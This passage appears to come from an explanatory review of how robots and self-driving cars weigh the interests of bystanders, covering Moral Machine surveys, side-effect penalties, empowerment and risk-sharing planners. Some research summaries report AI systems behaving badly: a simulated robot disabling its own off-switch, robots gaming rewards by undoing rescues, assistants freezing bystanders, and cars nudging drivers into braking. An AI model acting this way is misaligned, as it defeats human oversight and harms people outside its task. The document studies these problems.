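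Most people would like everyone else's car to minimise deaths while their own protects them. Economists call this a social dilemma, because if everyone buys accordingly, no car minimises deaths. The usual remedy is a law that applies to everyone. In a survey of 376 people, average support for a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to minimise deaths stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

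Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation might increase deaths. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule about sacrificing passengers would prevent 10 more. If the rule delayed purchases by one month, the delay would lead to about 83 deaths, more than the rule would prevent in eight years.

These answers are weak evidence of what people would do. The participants earned 25 cents each for rating a kind of car that nobody could yet buy, and the question drew their attention to the one situation in which it would kill them. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such early opinions might not last. A survey that makes people weigh several features against each other is closer to a real purchase. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026) reports such a survey, in which 1,032 Koreans chose between cars that differed in crash programming, liability for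 accidents and safety performance.

The gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy also matters for the voting system, because its result depends on the role in which people answer. Noothigattu and colleagues' voters answered as onlookers. A survey of owners about their own cars might well have produced different weights on passengers and pedestrians.

### Are such crashes too rare to matter?

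Many people object that a car will almost never face a choice between two groups of victims. A car that can choose whom to hit can usually brake instead, and engineers would do better to work on braking.

Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even unlikely events will happen once millions of self-driving cars are on the road, and that the software must contain some rule for them. Awad and colleagues add that nobody knows how often human drivers face such choices, since those who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them. They argue that society should agree on the rule beforehand, however rare the cases are.

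The reply shows that a rule is needed, but not that the Moral Machine is a good way to find one. Its scenarios assume complete certainty about who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic, but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. They also point out that harm is more often possible than inevitable, so a car mostly has to divide risk among the people around it. It does this whenever it positions itself between a cyclist and a lorry.

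People may agree more about these everyday choices. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries how a self-driving car should position itself in its lane, and found very similar views across the countries. If this finding is right, the cultural clusters matter less for ordinary driving than the Moral Machine results suggest.

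### Does public opinion settle what is right?

The other main objection is that counting opinions can't show what a car ought to do. For example, the visitors preferred to spare executives over homeless people. That preference was linked with income inequality, which suggests that a car trained on the answers would copy a society's prejudices into decisions about who lives.

Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy. But they argue that these preferences matter in practice, because people will buy self-driving cars and tolerate them on the road only if they find the rules acceptable. German guidelines from 2017, for example, forbid cars to distinguish between victims by age. A government that adopts such a rule should know how strongly people want to spare children, so that it can explain the rule before a crash happens.

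This is a good reason to run surveys, but not to let the results decide what the car does. Noothigattu and colleagues defend that step too. They argue that because philosophers haven't agreed on the correct principles after centuries of debate, a car can use society's view as an approximation. Legal and ethical principles can be added later, with the vote deciding the cases they don't cover.

That defence works only if somebody first decides what people may vote on. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that using gender and profession is contentious. Removing those features from the model is easy, but deciding to remove them is a moral judgement that can't come from the vote.

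The answers people can choose from also matter. The Moral Machine offers only two outcomes, so people can't say that the car should treat everyone equally. Because critics objected to this format, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) adds that option to a similar dilemma as a random choice.

Researchers also use the Moral Machine's averages as a standard for language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each model 10,000 such dilemmas and measures the distance between the model's nine preferences and the human averages. On this measure, a model that ignores social status counts as further from human judgment than one that favours executives as much as the website's visitors did.

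## What does a robot do to bystanders whose wishes it does not know?

Every method in the last few sections starts from people's answers, but bystanders rarely give any, and a robot that serves someone else can still harm them. Suppose Ana and Ben have rooms on the same corridor, and Ana's robot has to clear a heavy box from her doorway. It earns 20 points once she can get out and loses 1 point per second of work. Pushing the box in front of Ben's door takes 4 seconds and scores 16, while taking it to the end of the corridor takes 6 seconds and scores 14. The robot therefore pushes the box in front of Ben's door and shuts him in.

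Leaving Ben out of the reward function gives his interests a weight of zero, so saving two seconds outweighs any loss to him.

Robots already get in the way of strangers. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), a woman out for a run filmed a cluster of delivery robots on the pavement. Their operator, Coco, apologised and said that several robots had changed route at once as they left their station. Unlike those robots, which malfunctioned, Ana's robot works as designed.

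Researchers have proposed several ways to protect people like Ben without asking them what they want.

### Penalties for closing off options

One approach penalises the robot for changes that are hard to undo. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the robot maximises

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

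where β sets the strength of the penalty. The deviation depends on reachability. R(x; y) is 1 if the robot is already in state y, shrinks with each step it needs to get from x to y, and is 0 if it can't get there at all. Relative reachability is then

deviation = average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a room has 10 places for the robot to stand and two vases, each intact or broken, which makes 40 states. If delay doesn't matter, the robot can reach all 40 while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts 20 states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5β, and breaking both puts 30 out of reach, for 0.75β. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, would be β in both cases, so after breaking one vase the robot would incur no further penalty for breaking the other.

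The choice of baseline matters a great deal. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the robot crosses the restaurant. When the penalty meant to prevent harm used the starting state as its baseline, the robot took the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, because eating sushi is irreversible.

Another baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. This spares the customer, but a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, so it broke as it would have without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by simulating what follows to catch delayed effects.

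Even that baseline can fail in a car. On a winding road, a car that does nothing crashes and spills the passenger's coffee anyway, so it wouldn't be penalised for spilling the coffee while driving. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task. Their exact method also has to calculate how reachable each state is from every other state, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

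Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the long list of states with a short list of auxiliary goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an action this reward:

task reward − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(nothing))

Qᵢ is the highest score the robot could still reach on auxiliary goal i. Suppose it could reach scores of 4, 3 and 3 on three goals if it does nothing, and 2, 3 and 4 if it pushes a crate. Ignoring their signs, the changes add up to 3, and the original scores add up to 10. With λ = 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 3/10 ≈ 0.2 points for the push.

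The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything a person wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five were enough to keep a robot from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. In another test, an ordinary learning robot walked into a pacing person on its way to the goal, but the robot with the penalty didn't. The second robot had no information about injuries; it avoided the person because a collision would have changed how well it could score on its random goals.

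The penalty covers gains as well as losses, because a robot that disables its own off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal. Relative reachability counts only losses, and in Turner and colleagues' test the robot still disabled the switch under it. If λ, the strength of the penalty, is too low, the side effects return, and with λ above 1 the robot in these tests never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, with guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

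Neither penalty would reliably help Ben. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Be Considerate* that such methods measure only what the robot itself will still be able to do. Ana's robot can always push the box away again, so if delay doesn't matter, it can still reach every state and the reachability penalty is zero. Ben can't lift the box, but the formula doesn't include his abilities.

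### Reading preferences from the surroundings

A robot can infer some of what people want from their surroundings. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, so the robot should too.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into a calculation. Let θ stand for the weights in the reward function of the people who have been living there. Then

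P(current state | θ) = sum, over all histories that end in this state, of P(history | θ)

The software looks for the θ that makes the current state most probable. In the corridor, suppose residents have put down ten boxes over the past year, and none stands in front of a door. If doorways take up a third of the space and the residents didn't care about them, the chance of this placement would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. If they always kept doorways clear, it would be 1. A robot that had never encountered Ben and started with even odds would now assign a 98 per cent probability to the view that doorways should stay clear.

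Unlike a general penalty on side effects, this method can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Shah and colleagues tested it in small simulated worlds where a person, Alice, had acted before the robot arrived. In one, the robot was told only to go to a door. A battery-powered toy train was running and one battery was gone, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and put in the last battery. Robots that followed either of two side-effect penalties let the train stop, because using a battery is irreversible. In a similar world with a fragile train, a robot penalized for any change broke the train at once to keep it in the same place.

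The method fails where nobody has had a reason to act. When a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, it would have stayed intact whether or not she valued it, so the robot learned nothing about vases and walked through it.

Shah and colleagues also gave the robot the rules of its world and a list of features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, their software reproduced a specific skill from a single snapshot of it.

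A room reflects the wishes of the people who could arrange it, and bystanders may not be among them. A resident in a wheelchair may have put up with a cluttered corridor for years, and the robot could infer that everyone likes it that way. Cyclists leave hardly any trace on a road, so a vehicle could learn little about their wishes from it.

### Adding other people's future rewards

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put other people's prospects directly into the robot's objective. When the robot finishes its task, it receives an extra reward:

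total = α₁ × robot's own reward + α₂ × expected future reward of others

The robot has a list of possible value functions, which measure how well someone could do from each state, and a probability for each, so it doesn't need to know who the others are. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the task gets relative to other people. Another version, for people who are present at the same time, adds their rewards as they receive them.

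They tested that version on two simulated workers who share the only key to a factory. Each has to fetch materials, build a box inside and leave. The second worker follows a fixed routine, and the software trains the first. The table gives the results for α₁ = 1.

| α₂ | What the first worker does | First worker's reward | Second worker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
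| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key before leaving | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second worker use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key loses the first worker 1 point and saves the second 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second worker go first loses the first 8 points and saves the second 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ exceeds 1. A very small coefficient is therefore enough to prevent most of the harm here. The same is true of Ana's robot, which could spare Ben an hour behind his door with two seconds of work.

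Large coefficients can shift harm onto someone else. In another simulation, the shortest way to an exit led through a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever anyone crossed it. The robot walked around the garden when the owner's coefficient was 1, but when it was 10, the robot gave up 50 points to put up a fence, which forced a third person to take the long way too.

One variant protects against the worst case by using the lowest value on the list instead of the average. Another gives the robot no credit for leaving people better off than they were at the start. All versions need a realistic list of what bystanders might want, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't supply. They also acknowledge the problem of scale described in the earlier section on adding rewards.

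### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much a person's own actions influence what happens next, whatever the person wants. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It is the highest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the state that follows some steps later:

empowerment = max of [H(future state) − H(future state | actions)]

H is uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Someone in an open space who can step in four directions has four possible outcomes and controls which one happens, so their empowerment over one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, stepping in either one leaves the person where they are, so there are three possible outcomes and their empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Someone boxed in on all sides has 0 bits.

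Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that robots should raise people's empowerment when their goals are unknown. The usual alternative is to guess the goal from the person's actions, but a wrong guess can make matters worse. In one test, four blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that guessed between two possible goals, one of them correct, always got the person to the correct one, in 2.6 steps on average. When any square could be the goal, it succeeded only half the time. Sometimes it put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues.

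The assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded but took 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues also found that a rough substitute for empowerment helped real users land a simulated spacecraft.

Later work often uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information given how people and the robot actually behave, rather than its maximum. Someone who picks at random among four steps, two of them blocked, has an effective empowerment of 1.5 bits, while the maximum is 1.58. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made effective empowerment practical to estimate in more complex settings, including a simulated kitchen. It also proves that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a person a certain average reward, assuming that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen.

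People often give up options to pursue their goals. The paper gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places, which is no reason for a robot to discourage them. The paper also warns that designers must choose whom to empower.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Yang and colleagues, whose simulated assistants appeared in the first section, studied what that choice does to someone outside it. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less, and call the total J. Then

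bystander disempowerment = J with a reference assistant − J with the trained assistant

In the experiments, the reference is an assistant that acts at random. A positive difference means that the trained assistant has reduced the bystander's influence. This can happen even if every place remains accessible. If a robot wheels a patient to the garden at three o'clock whatever the patient does, the patient can reach the garden but has no influence over getting there.

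Their main theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the reference. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, and let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else it does differently. The bystander loses overall if

η × δ > ε

For example, if an assistant takes 10 extra trade-off actions and each takes at least 0.5 bits from the bystander, the bystander loses at least 5 bits. If the bystander gains no more than 3 bits elsewhere, the net loss is at least 2 bits. This is little more than arithmetic, and it doesn't predict which assistants will take such actions. But it shows that a cramped layout isn't enough to cause the harm, because the assistant also has to take the trade-off actions the layout makes possible.

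Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on generated layouts of a 5 by 5 grid, each with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two people walk towards their own goals by the shortest path, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. One kind of assistant maximises the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and the other works towards the user's inferred goal. Each trained for 250 rounds on each layout. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, with 100 layouts per row.

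| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Yang and colleagues call disempowerment a general phenomenon, but the table supports this less firmly than the range of 27 to 96 per cent suggests. They count any decrease, however small, so an assistant whose training had no consistent effect on bystanders would still show a decrease in about half the layouts. With standard errors of up to 5 percentage points, only the 96 per cent result and, less decisively, the 61 per cent result are above half by more than chance would easily explain. The results of 31 and 27 per cent are well below half, which means that in most layouts the bystander did no worse than with an assistant that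 acted at random.

The comparison between columns is stronger evidence because the layouts are the same. The assistant's objective made no significant difference when the assistant could only move adjacent boxes, but it made a large difference when the assistant could move any box or freeze the bystander.

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, either. Among those that maximised empowerment, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants have more ways to help the user, so they are less likely to pick one that obstructs somebody else. They explain the 96 per cent by saying that an assistant focused on one goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander. An assistant that maximises empowerment expects the bystander to move at random when it estimates the user's empowerment, so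 it has less to gain from freezing.

In some of the worst layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another moved boxes to create a narrow gap and then stood in it, though not in every training run. A third did nothing. The bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly whenever the user was nearby.

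All the people in these tests were programs with fixed behaviour. A real bystander would complain, step round the robot or move the box, and might start avoiding the room. The layouts are also unrepresentative of shared spaces, because the generator places boxes next to the user at the start and tries to keep the rest off the bystander's path. The bystander therefore probably has more influence to lose than the user.

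The estimates also differ from the definition because they assume that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random for the next three steps. They may therefore miss some of the harm done by an assistant that is ready to block every move.

### Counting the bystander too

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. When the assistant maximised the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer.

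That helps the bystander but leaves the user worse off, and equal weights are only one option. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which is hard to determine in a busy corridor.

A sum can also hide a complete loss. If Ana has 2 bits and Ben has none, the total is the same as if each had 1. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that favours equality. In its simplest form, with I for each person's power in bits, it is

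combined power = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …)

If two people have 1 bit each, the score is −log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, the score is −log₂(0.25 + 1), or about −0.32. If Ben has no power, the score stays below zero however much Ana gains, so no benefit to her can justify taking away his last bit.

They also measure power differently, by the goals a person could attain:

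I = log₂(sum, over possible goals, of C²)

C is the chance of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. A person who is sure of attaining any of four goals has 2 bits, and one with a 25% chance of attaining each has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The measure accounts for people's limited knowledge and skill, which standard empowerment ignores, but it requires a model of how people pursue a given goal. Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper. Their formula treats everyone alike, so a robot that followed it would give its owner no priority over a stranger, and few people may want to buy one.

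Protecting empowerment would do little for the cyclist in the overtaking example, who rated the close pass 1 out of 10. A car that passes with a gap of 0.9 metres blocks few of the places the cyclist could go next, and only for a few seconds, so it hardly changes their empowerment unless it hits them. To account for the danger, the car would have to estimate how likely a collision is and how badly it would hurt each person.

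## How can a vehicle weigh its passengers against other road users?

A self-driving car needs such estimates for everyone near it, and its motion planner has to act on them before the situation changes. The planner generates many candidate trajectories, each a few seconds long, scores them, and follows the best one for a fraction of a second. It repeats this many times a second with new sensor readings.

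The simplest planners score a manoeuvre only on progress and comfort, and treat other people only as obstacles to avoid. Passing a cyclist at 20 centimetres can then score as well as passing at 2 metres. Researchers have tried to improve on this by adding other people's risks to the score, by counting a share of other people's rewards as the car's own, or by replacing the score with ranked rules.

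### Sharing out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that picks the trajectory with the lowest total cost:

total cost = risk cost + comfort cost + mobility cost

The score includes comfort and mobility only for the car's own passengers. For a driver stuck behind the car, it includes the risk that the car will injure them but not the time they lose.

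The risk to each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to them. A neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain that is, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and corresponds roughly to the chance of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

change in A's speed = B's mass / (A's mass + B's mass) × relative speed

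If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist from behind at a relative speed of 5 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. The model converts these changes into harm using S-shaped curves fitted to US crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without protection. Unlike the Moral Machine, it ignores age, sex and every other personal trait.

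For each person, the planner takes the highest risk at any moment of the trajectory. It then combines these risks in three terms:

- Bayes: the average risk, J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
- Equality: the average difference in risk between two people, J_E = average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs
- Maximin: the greatest harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely, J_M = (greatest harm)^γ

The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks the last term, which would otherwise be far larger than the others. The table uses invented numbers to compare two ways of overtaking a cyclist. The wide pass uses the opposite lane, where another car is approaching.

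| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to cyclist | 1% × 0.4 = 0.0040 | 0.1% × 0.4 = 0.0004 |
| Risk to passenger | 1% × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 0.2% × 0.8 = 0.0016 |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 0 | 0.2% × 0.8 = 0.0016 |
| Bayes term | 0.0014 | 0.0012 |
| Equality term | 0.0027 | 0.0008 |
| Maximin term, γ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The Bayes and equality terms favour the wide pass. The maximin term favours the close pass, because a head-on crash would be worse than hitting the cyclist. With equal weights, the maximin term outweighs the other two. The vehicle chooses the wide pass only if γ is about 28 or more, so the value of γ determines who bears the risk.

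The equality term has a flaw of its own. With equal weights, the sum of the Bayes and equality terms falls whenever the risk to the safest person rises a little, even if nobody else becomes safer. Suppose only the passenger and the cyclist are involved, and the passenger's risk in the close pass rises from 0.0002 to 0.0012. The Bayes term rises by 0.0005, but the equality term falls by 0.001. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A larger weight on the Bayes term would remove the problem.

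A fourth term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person is responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars just because they know the cars will stop. They also give every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility because of its mass, which favours cyclists and pedestrians. But they acknowledge that software can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

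The formula for this discount also seems to contain an error. The Bayes term divides each person's risk by the number of people, but the printed formula doesn't divide the discount in the same way. With three people, anyone more than one third responsible would have a negative weight, and the car would improve its score by endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the discount must never reward this, so it presumably needs the same division.

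Finally, the planner sets a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking the cyclist would exceed this limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however late the passenger is. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and mobility and minimises the risk cost.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They left out responsibility because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, those to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower than with the selfish planner, while the car's own risk was similar. The evidence from simulated crashes is weaker, since there were few of them and the total harm to other road users was about the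 same under both planners.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend any particular weights or maximum risk. They want these to come from a social consensus, and suggest that countries or even individual users might choose differently. Letting users choose would bring back the earlier problem, in which the passenger decides how much risk the cyclist bears.

### Learning to limit risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the same three terms in reinforcement learning. Their software earns rewards for speed, progress and a smooth ride, but must keep its expected total risk cost below a limit:

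maximise expected reward, subject to expected risk cost ≤ η

During training, the software multiplies the risk cost by a penalty weight that grows while the cost is over the limit η and shrinks while it is under. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the software replays them more often than uneventful ones.

Li and Okhrin trained the software on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded in US cities and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average risks for the version with the strictest limit, 0.6, and for a standard version with no risk cost.

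| Whose risk counts in training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| The car's | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Counting only the car's own risk removed most of the danger to other people, because a collision usually involves both the car and someone else. Counting everyone's risk reduced that danger further. Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving also benefits the car, and it did make the car safer under two of the three limits they tried. Under the loosest limit, the car's own risk was lower when only that risk was counted (0.025) than when everyone's was (0.031).

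The training method also mattered a great deal, because including other people's risk in the objective doesn't protect them if the software fails to learn that objective. Li and Okhrin tested two simplified versions, one without the extra replays and one without a memory of past moments. In five of six comparisons, these versions put other people at more risk when training counted everyone's risk than when it counted only the car's.

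In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with congestion in the opposite lane. The standard version and both simplified versions tried to overtake with a very small gap. The full version, trained on everyone's risk, stayed behind the cyclist throughout. Staying behind was probably right given the oncoming traffic, but the risk measure would not have reflected how much it inconvenienced the passenger or anyone following.

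### Whose estimate of the risk?

Both planners estimate everyone's risk from the car's information. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises this because a driver who has the car in their blind spot does not know where it is going, even if the car's exact path is already planned. The paper's planner therefore calculates two risks for every pair of road users. It bases the risk to the car on the car's uncertainty about the other vehicle, and the risk to the other vehicle on that driver's estimated uncertainty about the car.

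The planner has three modes. The egoistic mode minimises only the first kind of risk, the altruistic mode only the second, and the collective mode the average of the two. In each mode, the planner also tries to keep to its route and speed. The collective mode in effect adds up everyone's risks with equal weights, so it isn't designed to equalise them.

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merges and a US highway. Compared with the egoistic mode, the collective mode raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic mode had the worst overall results because it put the car in much more danger without making other road users consistently safer than the collective mode did.

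Considering other people's uncertainty didn't always make the car more cautious. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they couldn't.

This makes the car's estimate of what others have noticed very important, because if it wrongly treats a cyclist as having seen it, it will pass more assertively than it should. The researchers set these uncertainties by hand at low, moderate or high, because models of how other people predict an automated car are still at an early stage. Their simulated traffic also didn't react to the car. The percentages come from the same risk model whose output the planner was minimising, so they don't show how injuries would change.

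Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, had a representative sample of Germans choose manoeuvres for everyday traffic on an interactive display. Participants were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users, although choosing on a screen put nobody in danger. This finding suits the collective mode better than that of Bonnefon and colleagues, whose surveys asked about certain death and found that car buyers wanted protection whatever the harm to others.

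### How much do drivers care about each other?

Risk covers only physical harm, and people on the road also want to save time and be treated with courtesy. Some drivers slow down to let others in and some don't. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe this difference with social value orientation, a measure from psychology. It expresses as an angle, φ, how much people value someone else's reward compared with their own:

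utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other person's reward

A driver at 0° is egoistic and considers only their own reward. A driver at 45° is prosocial and gives their own reward and the other person's equal weight, while a driver at 90° is altruistic and considers only the other person's. A driver at −45° is competitive and tries to maximise how far their own reward exceeds the other person's.

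A designer can also choose an angle for the car. Suppose the car applies the formula to the passenger's and the cyclist's ratings in the overtaking table. The close pass, rated 10 by the passenger and 1 by the cyclist, has the highest utility at any angle from −45° to about 39°. The wide pass, rated 6 and 6, has the highest utility between 39° and 45°, and waiting, rated 2 and 10, has the highest above that. The car therefore chooses the wide pass, which is the compromise, only within a range of 6 degrees. The following driver's ratings have no influence because this form of the formula covers only two people.

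The angle also has the problem of units described earlier. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) restricts its car to angles between 0° and 90° so that the car yields to pedestrians when necessary. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set the angle, or that the car could become more competitive when it needs to merge.

However, they mainly use the angle to predict what human drivers will do. They learned reward functions from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. The software then predicts a trajectory for each possible angle and compares the predictions with what the driver does.

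Suppose the car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The software predicts that, over two seconds, an egoistic driver would cover 30 metres and a prosocial one would brake and cover 24. The oncoming vehicle covers 25 metres. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the relative likelihood of that distance is 0.25 for an egoistic driver and 0.95 for a prosocial one. Starting from even odds, the probability that the driver is prosocial rises to 0.79, so the car can prepare to turn.

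Each driver's best move also depends on what the others do, which makes driving a game. Schwarting and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver would gain by changing only their own plan. The table below uses invented numbers for a car that wants to move into a lane ahead of another driver. In each cell, the first number is the car's reward and the second is the driver's.

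| | Driver brakes | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Car moves ahead | 8, 2 | −50, −50 |
| Car waits | 5, 6 | 5, 8 |

If the car and the other driver are both egoistic, there are two equilibria. Either the car moves ahead and the driver brakes, or the car waits and the driver keeps going. Real vehicles can follow infinitely many trajectories, so Schwarting and colleagues combine everyone's optimisation into a single problem that software can solve quickly. The solution is only locally optimal, so when there are several equilibria, the result may depend on where the search starts.

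They tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges. The baseline treated other vehicles as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. The table shows the mean squared error in predicted position, relative to that baseline.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Baseline without a game | 1.00 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each driver | 0.82 |
| Game with continually updated angles | 0.75 |

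Schwarting and colleagues report this as a 25 per cent reduction in error. That figure is for squared error, which somewhat exaggerates the improvement. In metres, the typical error fell by about 13 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the angles, not the game.

A driver's angle seems to describe what they are doing at the moment, which helps predict the next few seconds but may be a poor measure of how much they value other people. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic, then prosocial a few seconds later while opening a gap, then egoistic again once the other vehicle was in. Merging drivers were also more competitive on average than those already in the lane, perhaps because their lane was about to end.

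An accurate estimate of each person's social value orientation angle doesn't determine how much weight the car should give that person. If the car yields to drivers who refuse to yield and pushes in front of considerate ones, it penalizes people for being considerate. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) studies how the equilibrium shifts as players become more cooperative, and finds that designers can tune the weights to improve the group's overall result. The most cooperative driver could still wait longest even when the overall result is good.

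### When other drivers react to the car

Many planners predict what other drivers will do and then stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, pointed out that this makes cars defensive and hard to read, and that it ignores how people respond to the car. Their planner uses the response:

driver's response = the action that maximises the driver's reward, given the car's plan

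car's plan = the plan that maximises the car's reward, given that response

The car now chooses first and the driver responds. In the table above, if the car moves ahead, it predicts that the driver will brake, giving it a payoff of 8. If it waits, its payoff is 5. It therefore moves ahead, which rules out the second equilibrium.

In Sadigh and colleagues' work, the car learned to merge in front of a person to make them slow down, and to block two lanes so that the person moved to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. These signals emerged from the optimisation without anyone programming them. A user study suggested that the car could influence real people in the intended ways.

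In this method, the car uses the driver's reward only to predict how the driver will react, and making the driver better off adds nothing to the car's own reward. In the example, moving ahead raises the car's reward by 3 and lowers the driver's from 8 to 2. A car that maximised the sum of the two rewards would wait, because the total is 13 if it waits and 10 if it moves ahead. A car using Schwarting and colleagues' formula would wait at any angle above about 27°.

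Relying on the driver to react is also dangerous. If the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, both sides get a reward of −50. Moving ahead has a higher expected reward than waiting only if the driver brakes at least 95 per cent of the time. That would be an appalling safety standard, and the threshold depends on how severely the designer penalises a crash.

A car can find out more about a driver before committing itself. In later work, Sadigh and colleagues added a reward for becoming less uncertain about the driver:

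reward = uncertainty before − uncertainty after + λ × progress towards the goal

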